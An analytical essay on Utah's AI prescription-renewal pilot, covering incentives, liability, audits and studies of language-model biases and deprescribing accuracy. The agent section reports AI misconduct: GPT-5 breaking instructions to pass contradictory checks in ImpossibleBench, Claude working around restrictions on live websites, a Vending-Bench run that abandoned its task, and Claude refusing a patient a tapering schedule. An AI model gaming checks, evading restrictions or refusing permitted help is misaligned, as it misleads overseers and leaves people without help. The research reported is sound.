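Public documents don't show what reward, if any, Doctronic uses in training. In its proposal, which is part of the Utah agreement, the company agreed to measure the share of eligible requests "approved without modification" and to compare the software with "physician decision-making patterns". These measures fit the premise that operators reward continuing and agreement. However, a benchmark in a report to the state isn't necessarily a training target, and Doctronic also promises to feed clinical outcomes back into training. If those outcomes included harm from medicines that patients no longer needed, the premise would be much weaker.

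The prices also give the company a financial reason to approve renewals. Patients pay $4 for a renewal, while a request that the software doesn't clear can lead to a free video visit, normally priced at $39 according to the proposal. The visit presumably costs the company less than that to provide, but escalating is still likely to cost it more than approving.

The best reply is that a harmful approval could cost Doctronic far more than $39. The agreement makes the company fully responsible for monitoring its software, leaves injured patients free to sue, and lets the state end the agreement at any time for any reason. One widely reported death could put the company out of business, so it has good reason to be cautious.

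Escalating cases to a person may protect a company from blame. LaRocco and colleagues gave clinicians four hypothetical cases in which a patient was harmed, and asked how responsible various parties were. The clinicians held organisations more responsible than individuals, but accepted more responsibility themselves when the software had passed the case to a clinician for review. A company that expects courts to assign responsibility the same way has a reason to escalate.

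Liability works only when someone notices the harm and connects it to the renewal. It should make the company careful with blood thinners, because a major bleed is sudden and its likely cause is obvious. But a patient who takes unneeded omeprazole for ten years is unlikely to sue anyone. Liability therefore does little to correct the reward for most missed stops, because both depend on visible harm.

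Utah has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the software's renewals, as long as she has no direct contact with the patient or another provider. This is fair to a physician who didn't make the renewal decision, but it gives her less reason to check it.

### What audits can find

Random audits are a good way to correct one-sided feedback because they give every kind of approved request some chance of getting a label. The Utah Department of Commerce describes the pilot's eventual review of 5–10% of renewals as random sampling, so in principle it should include requests that look too ordinary to question.

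An audit could still find few missed stops. The system that approves all 1,000 requests approves 80 of them wrongly. A 5% audit would cover 50 renewals, about 4 of them missed stops. If the auditors notice a quarter of these, they find one. Scaling up from the sample would suggest 20 missed stops in 1,000 renewals, when the true number is 80.

Repeated renewals give the audit more chances to catch a missed stop. A patient who renews every 90 days for two years makes about eight requests. If each has a 10% chance of selection, the chance that an auditor sees at least one is 1 − 0.9⁸, or about 57%. With a 5% sample, it is about 34%. But if the auditor has only the software's notes, seeing the omeprazole request eight times may not help, because none of the notes include the reason to stop.

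So audits weaken the premise about feedback, and how much depends more on what the auditor can see than on how many cases she checks. A small audit with full hospital records might find more missed stops than a review of every renewal without those records.

### Human renewers lack information too

The software's information is incomplete, but so is the information clinicians use now. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) makes this its main reply to critics, and it is a strong one, because a covering clinician may never open the discharge summary.

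The software might collect more information than the clinician does, because it questions every patient and she may ask nothing. The state has heard anecdotal reports that the software sometimes takes a more thorough medical history. If a patient requests more cough medicine but reports that her cough ended in March, the software has found a reason to stop that the clinician would probably have missed.

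Software that only decides whether to continue a prescription is at a disadvantage when the patient doesn't know why the drug should stop. She may not know that a specialist meant it to last six weeks. A clinician can open her record if something seems odd, while software without access to the record can only escalate or approve. The software would therefore probably miss different cases than a hurried clinician would, and it isn't clear which would miss more.

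This reply challenges the step from missing information to an *increase* in missed stops. It doesn't refute the premise, which concerns only what the system lacks. If a clinician would have approved the same request without looking, automation hasn't made that patient worse off.

### What happens to visits

A clinician who approves a renewal without reading the record may still use the request to bring the patient in for a visit. Mello's concern in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* about lost preventive care depends on this practice.

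Gerke and colleagues raise the same concern in a 2026 *New England Journal of Medicine* article, excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*. They warn that automated refills without a defined end point may prevent conversations "that could curb polypharmacy or medication overuse". *Polypharmacy* is the regular use of many medicines at once, often defined as five or more.

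A visit leads to a stop only if somebody asks whether the prescription should end, and the agreement doesn't require anyone to ask. The objection is that visits will continue, since Utah limits the number of renewals without one and many patients will see their own doctor anyway. Visits could even improve if software handled renewal requests and doctors spent the time on patients.

A small change in visits could outweigh a large improvement at renewal. The table again starts with 80 medicines that should be stopped or changed, and the other numbers are invented.

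| | Present practice | Software, visits unchanged | Software, fewer useful visits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Caught at renewal | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Caught at a visit | 30 | 30 | 15 |
| Missed | 40 | 30 | 45 |

In both software columns, the system catches twice as many cases at renewal as clinicians do now. Missed stops fall to 30 or rise to 45 depending on what happens at visits. A comparison of the software with physicians on the same set of requests leaves out the visits, so it can't detect this difference.

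The most important claim in the argument, that nobody else will judge when to stop a medicine, is also the weakest. It is plausible, and doctors' habit of relying on one another's renewals supports it, but there are no published figures from the pilot on whether its patients see their doctors less or stop fewer medicines.

### Why barring a system from stopping treatment can be sound

Still, there are good reasons not to let the software stop medicines by itself. A renewal extends a prescription that a clinician once approved, by at most 90 days in Utah, and the next request offers another chance to notice a problem. Wrongly stopping a blood thinner, by contrast, could cause a stroke before anyone reviews the decision. Many medicines also need tapering and follow-up, so even a correct decision to stop can harm the patient if the software can't manage those steps.

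The escalation threshold makes the case stronger. Suppose a wrong stop does 100 units of harm, and p is the probability that stopping is correct. If the software stops a medicine itself, the expected harm is (1 − p) × 100. If it escalates and the physician decides correctly, the loss is 1 unit. Stopping without escalating is better only when (1 − p) × 100 < 1, so p must be above 99%.

In 20 of the requests, there is a 90% chance that the medicine should stop or change. If stopping is right whenever continuing is wrong, software that stopped all 20 would make 2 wrong stops, causing 200 units of harm, compared with 20 units for escalating them all. Even if the software were certain, letting it stop the medicine would save only the physician's review. So when escalation works, little is lost by not letting the software stop medicines.

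Lifting the ban also wouldn't remove the bias that the argument describes. If a system approves a request with a 40% chance of being a mistake, because its reward leaves out most of the harm, it wouldn't stop that medicine even if it could. It should have escalated the request, which it already has the power to do.

Narrower powers also limit what can go wrong if someone misleads the software. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, an outside test of how the pilot's software handles deliberate misuse found potential vulnerabilities, although the office judged that existing safeguards make harm to typical users much less likely. A confused or dishonest patient could at worst get more of a medicine already prescribed. That is dangerous with some drugs, but letting the software change treatment would add other dangers.

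Professional opinion favors caution. The editorial *Artificial Intelligence Should Not Prescribe Alone* finds that current evidence may support supervised use in selected tasks but not independent decisions about medicines, including deprescribing. In the survey by LaRocco and colleagues, 23.5% of clinicians supported autonomous refills of low-risk drugs for patients without complex conditions. Support was 5% or less for new prescriptions and for refills of high-risk drugs. The survey didn't ask about stopping. Both sources also weigh against unsupervised renewals by software, so they support the ban on stopping more clearly than the permission to continue.

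The defence fails if escalated requests go unanswered, or if the software rarely escalates. A designer who relies on it has to show that cases reach a physician and that the physician then considers stopping.

### Ideal review or present practice

The licensing board's standard was a fresh clinical assessment at every renewal. By that standard, almost any system misses stops, and so do most clinicians. The state's office compares the software with what patients get now. The argument is that missed stops *increase*, so whether it is right depends on how the software compares with present practice.

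Counting missed stops still requires ideal review. Reviewers have to establish that 80 of the 1,000 medicines should be stopped before anyone can tell whether clinicians miss 40 of them and the software 45. If the reviewers are no more thorough than the clinicians, stops that the clinicians or the software missed will look like correct decisions.

Some patients now have a doctor who reviews every medicine once a year, and automated renewal could be worse for them. Others get a quick approval from someone they have never met. In an extract on *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* from Stanford's AI institute, Mello points out that renewals requested by email are unpaid work for overloaded prescribers, and that many long-term prescriptions change little. For patients who now get only a quick approval, the software might do as well or better.

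Some patients run out of tablets because their prescriptions aren't renewed. Gerke and colleagues note that automated refill programmes have meaningfully increased adherence to several classes of drugs. The same effect keeps people on medicines they no longer need. A full comparison would include both the benefit to a patient who didn't run out of her blood thinner and the unnecessary treatment of a patient who stayed on omeprazole but would have been fine if it had run out.

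## Whether language models and agents favour carrying on

A renewal system may approve too readily because of its reward, but the language model inside it may also be biased toward continuing. The model learned from text written by people, who often leave things as they are. If it learned the same tendency, correcting the reward would not fully fix the excess approvals.

Researchers can use paired questions to test whether a language model favours carrying on, but few have done so for status quo, omission or sunk-cost bias. Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 2.8 million answers from 45 models in *The Bias is in the Details*, but the eight biases they tested did not include these three.

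### Omission bias in moral dilemmas

In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025) gave models and a representative sample of 285 Americans the same 22 dilemmas. When acting would break a moral rule but do more good overall, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than the people. An earlier version, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, names the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3.

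A second experiment repeated the finding. Most of the models also tended to answer "no" whatever the question, so their advice could flip when the wording changed. Neither GPT-4o nor people showed this tendency. According to PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, both biases persisted in the models when the dilemmas were closer to everyday life.

A bias towards continuing is easy to confuse with a bias towards answering "no". Suppose a model answers "no" 80% of the time when asked whether a patient should stop her medicine, and 40% of the time when asked whether she should carry on with it. It favours continuing in 80% of its answers to the first question and 60% of its answers to the second. The average, 70%, is a fairer estimate of how often it favours continuing, and the bias towards "no" accounts for the 10-point difference on either side. A renewal system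 that only asked its model "Is there a reason to stop?" would get the 80% figure.

Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, also reports a lean towards "no" in five models, including GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, that classified legal texts in English. Braun's counts don't support this. One prompt asked whether the model agreed that, say, a clause was valid, and another asked whether it disagreed. A consistent model says "no" to exactly one of the two, so over 3,394 texts it should say "no" 3,394 times in total. GPT-4o said it 3,453 times, which is close to that total. The other four said it between 2,374 and 2,712 times, which is a lean towards "yes", though the double negative may simply have confused them. Braun found no clear pattern in German and Polish. The evidence for a lean towards "no" therefore comes mainly from the moral dilemmas.

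Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" was enough to alter models' moral judgements, and they reject earlier conclusions drawn from such tests. Cheung and colleagues reworded their questions to address one such problem of presentation and still found the omission bias.

A renewal also differs from a moral dilemma. Approving and refusing a request are both actions, so it isn't obvious which a model with omission bias would favour.

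### Status quo bias

In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg and colleagues (2024) tested 20 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3.1 405B, for 30 biases. They wrote 200 scenarios about managers and made five versions of each scenario for each bias. In the status quo test, the model chose between two options, one of which the prompt described as already in place. A second prompt swapped the descriptions. A model that favoured whichever option was in place would score above zero on a scale from −1 to 1.

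On average, the models scored well below zero, meaning that they tended to favour the option that was not in place. Only one other bias of the 30 was strongly reversed. The result counts against the assumption that models inherit status quo bias from people. It might not apply to medicine, though, because the models may have learned to favour change from writing about management, which is full of advice to change things.

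These were single questions with no conversation before them, whereas renewal software talks to the patient first. Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, used the same scenarios for nine biases, including status quo bias, but put a user's message before the question. Even a neutral message increased the average bias in seven of eight models. A message that displayed a bias increased the average by 0.022 to 0.051 on the same scale in six models, compared with no message, while GPT-4o hardly changed and Claude 3.5 Haiku became less biased. Displaying a particular bias didn't increase that bias more than others, so a patient who says she has always taken her tablets may not be especially likely to tip the model towards renewing them. But the study measured only the size of each bias, so a strong preference for change would count the same as a strong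 preference for the status quo.

Pilli and Nallur (2026), in *Emulating Aggregate Human Choice Behavior and Biases with GPT Conversational Agents*, tested whether models playing human participants would reproduce human status quo bias. They gave three of Samuelson and Zeckhauser's questions to GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the smaller versions of both. When prompted only to act as a participant, GPT-4.1 reportedly showed the bias on the two questions where people did. When told to be highly susceptible to bias, it showed the bias on all three. GPT-5 matched people least well of the models tested.

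The measure behind these comparisons is faulty. In the question about investments, 74% of people who already held a moderate-risk company's shares kept them, while only 22% of those who held the high-risk shares switched to the moderate-risk ones. That is a large status quo effect, but Pilli and Nallur report almost none because their effect size compares the 74% with the 78% who kept the high-risk shares. It measures whether people kept one option more often than the other. If the models' figures come from the same calculation, they can't show whether any of the four models favours the status quo.

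### Attempts to remove bias

*CogBias* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B on 3,000 pairs of questions from the collection by Malberg and colleagues. One question in each pair contained something meant to trigger a bias, such as an irrelevant number. In 19.8% of pairs, the trigger moved the answer by more than 10 percentage points. The pairs covered all 30 biases, but the paper gives no separate figure for status quo bias. Its breakdown lists only the five biases that responded best to a corrective instruction and the five that responded worst, and status quo bias is in neither group.

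The instruction was to think carefully, rely only on objective facts and expected outcomes, and evaluate every option fairly. It lowered the models' accuracy on these questions by an average of 4.4 percentage points. On questions that offered a small reward soon or a larger one later, accuracy fell from 42.8% to 21.8%. The same approach worked well for a different problem, the tendency to pick the first answer in a list.

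The way Huang and colleagues score answers makes it doubtful that telling a renewal system to be impartial would backfire. They count an answer as accurate if it matches the one the model gave without the trigger, even though some triggers are relevant evidence. In the test for the planning fallacy, the trigger is a record of similar projects that overran. The biased response is to ignore that record, yet this scoring would count a model that ignored it as accurate and one that allowed more time as biased. The instruction to be impartial may have lowered some scores by getting the models to use information they should use.

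Huang and colleagues also tried to remove bias from inside the two open models. As a language model processes a prompt, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, its *activations*. The researchers recorded these for prompts that recommended a mental shortcut and for otherwise identical prompts that warned against it. The average difference between the two gave a direction, v. While the model answered new questions, they replaced its activations h with

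h − αv,

where α sets the strength of the change.

At the best settings, this reduced the models' judgement biases by 27.9%. However, random directions did about as well as the learned one. At one fixed strength, Llama's bias score fell by 0.121 with the learned direction and 0.111 with random ones, and Qwen's fell by 0.120 and 0.123. The method may therefore work mostly by disturbing the model, which would also explain the damage it did. Qwen's average score on 25 other tests fell by 19 points, and its score on a set of medical questions fell by as much as 50.5. Llama lost almost nothing on those tests, but only because the researchers ran them with α at 0.1, where its judgement biases fell by about 6%. The larger reduction needed an α of 2.6. The present evidence does not justify applying the method to a renewal system.

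### Sunk costs and failing projects

A model that reasoned from sunk costs might treat the two years a patient has already taken omeprazole as a reason to continue it for a third. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, tested gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, for this kind of reasoning by measuring how much more often it continued a project after money had been spent on it. The 12 versions of the test varied the personality in the prompt, whether the story was from a textbook or newly invented, and whether the prompt named the experiment. The effect is about 35 percentage points in people, but no version produced it in the model, and in nine of the 12 the difference was exactly zero. Bose also cites a study of eight other models in which sunk-cost effects were weak or negligible.

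Another of Bose's tests used the classic conformity study, in which several people give an obviously wrong answer to see whether the last person will go along with them. The model gpt-oss-120B never went along when the prompt gave no hint of what the test was, but did so 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the experiment, sometimes after stating the right answer. Models are trained on text about famous experiments, so a human-like result on a well-known questionnaire may be recall of what participants are supposed to do.

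Barkett, Long and Kröger (2025), in *Getting out of the Big-Muddy*, tested OpenAI's o4-mini for *escalation of commitment*, investing more in a failing course of action because one has already invested in it. The model invested $10 million in one of two divisions of a company, was told how that division had performed, and then split another $20 million between the two. It gave its first choice an average of $14.41 million after good results and $4.65 million after bad ones. People in the original experiment were most likely to keep funding a failing division when they had chosen it themselves. The model gave a failing division slightly less when it had chosen the division itself than when a predecessor had.

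Two changes to the set-up reversed this. Two copies of the model deciding together as equals escalated in 99.2% of cases, compared with 46.2% when one copy decided and the other advised. In another version, the prompt cast the model as an executive who had championed a failing division for more than 20 years, and the model gave that division 68.95% of the money. The executive also had stock options tied to the division, a divorce under way and a child's college fees to pay, so the prompt included several reasons besides past spending to protect the division. The result for equal partners is harder to dismiss, and it matters to anyone who hopes a second AI reviewer will catch cases where the first should have stopped. But it comes from 500 trials with one model and an imaginary budget.

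### Copying what people do

Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, propose that models become biased by copying human behaviour, even when the behaviour reveals no preference or the text calls it a mistake. They told GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B that people preferred one of two invented currencies of equal value. The models then favoured that currency in their own choices, though less so when it cost them more. They favoured it even when the reported choices were uninformative, such as people taking 28 units of one currency over 26 of the other. In a further experiment, the models read scientific papers that described loss aversion as a bias, and they showed more loss aversion when a paper reported more of it.

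Yechiam and Tarabeih didn't test status quo bias, and they supplied the human behaviour in the prompt, so their experiments don't show where a model's existing biases came from. But a pharmacy record also reports what people did, so a model could treat eight renewals of omeprazole as eight separate endorsements.

Copying people doesn't easily explain the omission bias in the moral dilemmas, because the models showed a stronger bias than people did. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the extra training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source. If so, the bias could change from one release to the next, and a result for Claude 3 would be a poor guide to its successors.

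### Agents that meet an obstacle

Outside moral dilemmas, these tests give little reason to think that a model by itself leans towards continuing. If a renewal system does lean that way, its reward, instructions or available options are more likely causes. The tests are also out of date. The newest commercial model in any of them is GPT-5, from August 2025, and the faulty measure makes its results unusable.

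Questionnaires may be a poor guide to long tasks, because an agent has a goal and a model answering a single question does not. One way to study agents is to give them an impossible task. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it described a test in which it had removed the images from questions about images. The older o3 still gave confident answers 86.7% of the time, whereas GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. A newer model can evidently be much better at reporting an obstacle.

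GPT-5 did far worse when it could appear to succeed. In *ImpossibleBench* (2025), Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini altered programming tasks so that the automatic checks contradicted the written instructions. An agent could pass only by breaking the instructions, and the right response was to point out the contradiction. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one version and 54% in another, where the rate fell to 9% when the researchers gave it a way to flag the task for a human. This supports giving a renewal system an explicit and easy way to escalate, although the same change helped some other models much less.

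*Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Claude took unintended actions on real websites during tests and internal work. In most of these cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for its internal evaluations. The report collects cases in which something went wrong, so it can't show how often Claude stops when it meets a restriction. An agent handling a renewal might similarly respond to an answer that requires escalation by rephrasing the question until the patient gives a different answer.

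Agents can also quit too early. In *Vending-Bench* (2025), Backlund and Petersson had models run a vending-machine business for months in a simulation. In one run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went to restock the machine before its order had arrived, treated the missing goods as a disaster and declared the business closed. The simulation had no way to close a business, so it kept charging the daily fee of $2, and the model tried to report the charges to the FBI as a crime. Other runs with the same model made a healthy profit, so the same model can persist in one run and give up in another, depending on how it interprets its situation.

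## Whether language models can tell when a medicine should stop

A language model that isn't biased towards continuing treatment could still handle renewals badly if it can't identify which patients no longer need a drug. Researchers usually test this by giving a model a patient's records and asking it to review every medicine and propose changes. A continuation-only system has an easier job, because it only has to detect a possible problem. The most useful tests therefore score detecting a problem separately from choosing the remedy.

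### A test on NHS patients

*A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, the OpenAI model that Bose had tested for sunk-cost reasoning, on the records of patients in Cheshire and Merseyside. The records listed diagnoses, prescriptions and test results as codes, without the doctors' written notes. The model had to list any safety problems, decide whether the patient needed an intervention and propose one. An experienced clinician marked its answers for 277 patients. The researchers deliberately included many complicated cases, so the raw figures don't describe an average practice.

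The clinician judged that 206 patients needed an intervention and 71 did not. The system flagged all 206, a *sensitivity* (the share of real problems that a test detects) of 100%. It did not flag 59 of the other 71, a *specificity* (the share of problem-free cases that a test clears) of 83.1%. Its performance fell sharply when it had to identify the problem and propose a remedy.

| Patients who needed an intervention | Number |
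| --- | --- |
| All | 206 |
| System flagged some problem | 206 |
| System identified every problem correctly | 121 |
| System also proposed a suitable intervention | 71 |

The model gave fully correct answers for 130 of 277 patients (46.9%), including 59 it rightly left alone. It was fully correct for only about a third of the patients who needed action. Scores were also lower for people on 15 or more medicines than for people on four or fewer, even though people on many medicines have the most to gain from deprescribing.

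### Errors in both directions

Normand and colleagues found 178 failures and sorted them into five types.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acting too confidently on uncertain information | 51 | Withholding methotrexate, a specialist's drug, without suggesting that anyone ask the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without adjusting it to the patient | 49 | Adding a blood-pressure drug for a woman of 82 whose frailty and risk of falls may outweigh the benefit |
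| Misunderstanding how care works in practice | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as an accidental duplicate, when together they made up the intended dose |
| Getting a fact wrong | 25 | Stating that a brand of angina tablet contained clopidogrel |
| Choosing the right goal but an unsafe way to reach it | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of tapering it |

In some of these failures, the system did not suggest stopping a medicine that should have been stopped. An 87-year-old man with dementia was receiving palliative care for comfort near the end of life. The system identified a duplicate prescription and a drug interaction that was contributing to his falls, but it didn't flag his statin. A 75-year-old woman was taking omeprazole for no obvious reason. The system flagged that she needed folic acid with her methotrexate, but it didn't flag the omeprazole.

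In another case, an 80-year-old woman with heart disease, kidney disease and severe frailty had stopped taking aspirin, a statin, an ACE inhibitor and a beta blocker nine months earlier. The system advised restarting all four. Status quo bias can't explain this, because her status quo was to take none of them. The system seems instead to have applied the guideline for each disease in turn, a practice that also leads doctors to keep adding prescriptions.

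The system also recommended unsafe stops. For four patients, it advised abruptly stopping a drug that needed tapering. For four others, it advised ending a treatment before a replacement was in place, including the contraceptive pill of a 27-year-old woman who had not yet discussed an alternative. For a patient with low blood pressure, it advised stopping the beta blocker that was helping to control an irregular heartbeat, although stopping another of the patient's drugs would have been safer.

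A clinician estimated that 48.3% of the failures would cause no harm if someone followed the advice without checking it, and 43.5% would cause only mild harm. The only failure the clinician rated as potentially severe was advice to stop verapamil immediately in a 76-year-old woman with heart failure. Verapamil is dangerous in heart failure, but she was probably taking it to control her heart rate, and stopping it safely required a replacement.

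The model's instructions may have encouraged that answer. They included "Stop verapamil immediately" as an example of a good intervention for a patient on a different combination of drugs, and they prohibited vague advice and referrals without a stated action. Normand and colleagues wanted to keep the model from telling everyone to see a doctor, and they acknowledge that this may have made it overconfident. A renewal system that can escalate has a safer option.

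The instructions may also explain some of the missed stops. The model had to check every active medicine for interactions, contraindications, wrong doses, missing companion drugs, missing blood tests, allergies and personal risk factors, but not for whether the patient still had a reason to take it. An intervention also required a "substantial risk", which unneeded omeprazole seldom poses, and the instructions listed preventive medicines in very frail patients as needing no intervention. So the test shows how this model performed with these instructions, and adding a question about the reason for each drug might noticeably improve the results.

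### The clinician and the reference standard

The clinician could see the system's answer while marking each case. People who see a suggested answer first tend to stay close to it, an effect called *anchoring*. The clinician accepted 206 of the system's 218 flags and found no problem in any of the 59 patients it had cleared.

The sensitivity of 100% is probably too high, because the system's results varied between runs. When the researchers ran it repeatedly, patients it had cleared the first time were cleared again in only 62.9% of runs. A different run would therefore have flagged more than a third of them, and a clinician who accepted nearly 95% of flags might have accepted some of those too.

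Normand and colleagues tried to measure the effect of anchoring. They calculated that the system would agree with its own earlier answers 87.8% of the time, whereas the clinician agreed with the system 95.7% of the time, and they took the gap of 7.9 percentage points as the minimum effect. But an independent judge can agree with a system more often than the system agrees with itself. If the system flags a patient in nine runs out of ten, two runs will match 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, but a clinician who independently thinks the patient has a problem will agree with 90% of runs. Anchoring is still likely, but its size is unknown.

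The researchers had hoped to use records of what happened to real patients instead of relying on a clinician. English practices record the outcome of a medication review with codes such as "Recommendation to stop drug treatment" or "Recommendation to continue with drug treatment". But 30.8% of medicines changed within three months of reviews that found a problem, and 30.2% changed after reviews that found none, which suggests that the codes didn't reflect real decisions. Perhaps nobody carried out the advice, or doctors chose the codes carelessly. Either way, the records can't show which medicines should have stopped.

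Fixed rules for spotting dangerous prescriptions were a better guide, but not sufficient. Of 73 patients flagged by such a rule, the clinician thought 22 needed no intervention for the flagged problem.

### GPT-4o and the published criteria

Socrates and colleagues tested the two halves of the task separately on 92 emergency-department patients aged 65 or over, who were on 626 medicines in total. GPT-4o first used the medication lists to pick out which of the 81 selected criteria, mostly from Beers and STOPP, might be relevant. It then read test results and notes to decide whether each medicine met a criterion and should be stopped.

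*Precision* is the share of a system's positive answers that are right. *Recall*, another name for sensitivity, is the share of true cases that it finds. The *F1 score* combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

It is high only when both are high.

| Step | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Finding relevant criteria | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.86 |
| Recommending deprescribing | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.58 |

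GPT-4o recommended deprescribing much more often than the medical students who reviewed the same medicines (11.6% against 1.91%), but fewer than half of its recommendations to deprescribe were right. In one case, it advised stopping a blood thinner in a patient who had recently had a clot. In another, it advised against a diuretic that can disturb the body's salts because it inferred a salt problem from the patient's kidney disease, although it had no current measurement.

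GPT-4o dates from 2024, so these figures are a poor guide to current models, but they show why the same score can mean different things for different uses. In the earlier example of 1,000 renewals, it was worth escalating any request with more than a 5% chance of being a mistake. If 47% of the flagged medicines should be stopped, sending them all to a physician is easily worthwhile. The advice about the blood thinner would then waste a few minutes of the physician's time instead of endangering the patient. GPT-4o's failure to flag a quarter of the needed stops is more worrying for a continuation-only system.

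That quarter may be an underestimate. Physicians checked only the 126 cases in which GPT-4o and a student disagreed, so they would have missed any unneeded drug that both overlooked. The students also often disagreed with each other about whether to deprescribe. In a preliminary check, their agreement was 0.33 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

Socrates and colleagues also tested whether GPT-4o could refer low-confidence cases to a human. They asked it each question five times and used the majority answer's weighted share as its confidence score. The scores clustered near the top even though many of the answers were wrong. Setting aside the least confident cases raised the F1 score for recommendations from 0.62 to at most 0.73. A system that referred only low-confidence cases would therefore approve many of its mistakes.

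### Continue, deprescribe or stop

The test closest to the omeprazole decision is RxReduce, by Michaels and colleagues. Their program searches a patient's hospital notes, applies the deprescribing.org algorithm for acid-suppressing drugs and outputs "continue", "deprescribe" or "stop". They tested it on six invented cases and 37 from patients who left a San Francisco hospital with a prescription for one of these drugs. The paper appeared in October 2026, but the program uses versions of Meta's Llama 3 from 2024.

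| What the program searched | Precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full notes (baseline) | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Summaries written by the model | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Each summary followed by the full note | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.84 |

The scores appear to be averages over the three possible answers, so the formula gives only roughly the same F1.

The best version got 37 of the 43 cases right. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 73% to 93%. Michaels and colleagues also seem to have used the same cases to choose between versions, which tends to overstate the chosen version's accuracy. They labelled the cases themselves, and one pharmacist confirmed every label. They note that the program's alternative answers were often reasonable.

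An expert's label can go out of date. In *Lessons Learned from Evaluation of LLM based Multi-agents in Safer Therapy Recommendation*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used a standard case about a woman with an ulcer caused by aspirin. The preferred answer was to change the aspirin and stop her proton pump inhibitor, but they also accepted answers that kept the inhibitor, because current guidelines recommend continuing it.

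RxReduce is encouraging for patients like the 82-year-old woman, but it depends on hospital notes, which a renewal system working from pharmacy records can't access.

### Tests of newer models

No published test covers how the strongest models available at the end of 2026 decide whether patients should stop medicines they already take. The closest tests used models from spring 2026 or earlier, and most covered slightly different questions.

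Hou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Counterfactual Sensitivity to Patient Information in Medication-Safety Reasoning*, gave 28 models multiple-choice questions based on safety rules, some from the Beers criteria. In some questions they changed a detail, such as the patient's age or kidney function, so that a rule started or stopped applying. Average accuracy was 63.6% on the ordinary questions and 45.1% on the altered ones. Many models kept warning about a drug after the reason for the warning had gone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right 62.0% of the time when the change made a warning necessary and 35.3% of the time when it made one unnecessary.

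In a renewal system, this mistake would cause needless escalations rather than missed stops. The strongest model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, didn't show this pattern. It scored 74.6% when a detail triggered a warning and 77.9% when a detail removed one, but it answered both questions correctly in only 48.3% of linked pairs. The test format may have exaggerated the problem, because the right answer was often "None of the above" when a rule stopped applying. Normand and colleagues cite a study in which accuracy fell from 85% to 60% after researchers made that the correct choice.

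Open-ended questions are harder because the model has to find the problem on its own. *Frontier Large Language Models for Comprehensive Medication Review in CKD Patients* describes an April and May 2026 test of five models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 50 invented kidney patients, each taking 8 to 12 medicines. The models' F1 scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.49, and they omitted 22% to 48% of the safety-critical points. GPT-5.4 fabricated nothing, while DeepSeek R1 had a fabrication rate of 54%. The omissions are a more direct warning for renewals than the multiple-choice scores, although the test covered every kind of medication problem and didn't report unneeded drugs separately.

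*RxEval* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 models on hospital prescribing but left out "routine and continued orders", so it did not test whether models can tell when to stop a medicine. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) used prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, with the official answers as the standard. *Evaluating Generative AI for Deprescribing* (Pavon, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a plan for a more relevant comparison, between a model and pharmacists, geriatricians and nurses on 100 cases from a deprescribing programme for US veterans. The comparison would cover tapering schedules as well as the choice of drug. The conference abstract gives no results.

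### Knowledge, context, missing data or no way to stop

Lack of medical knowledge is probably the smallest obstacle. *Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared 18 models with 27 hospital pharmacists on prescription errors from textbooks. The best models matched or beat the pharmacists on some tasks. In the NHS test, factual errors made up only 25 of the 178 failures.

A model that can explain how to stop a drug may also not explain it to a patient. *IatroBench* (2026) describes a question from a patient who has taken alprazolam, a benzodiazepine, for three years and can't see a new psychiatrist for six weeks. In all five graded answers, Claude Opus refused to give the patient a tapering schedule, but it gave one when a physician asked. Refusing may have been prudent, because withdrawal can cause seizures and nobody would have supervised the taper. Still, a test in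 which doctors ask the questions may not predict what a model will tell patients.

Applying knowledge to a particular patient is harder. *Coupled Graph–Policy Distillation for Personalized Medication Safety in Older Adults with Multimorbidity* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 201 invented cases based on guidelines for older people. The models found 98% to 99% of the drugs to avoid, but got the whole decision right, including cautions and alternatives, in only 32% to 38% of cases. That scoring is strict, and three clinicians who rated 40 cases without knowing which system had produced each answer gave Gemini an average of 3.77 out of 5 for correctness. A model that reliably finds the drugs to avoid could be good at escalating cases even if it handles the rest of the decision poorly.

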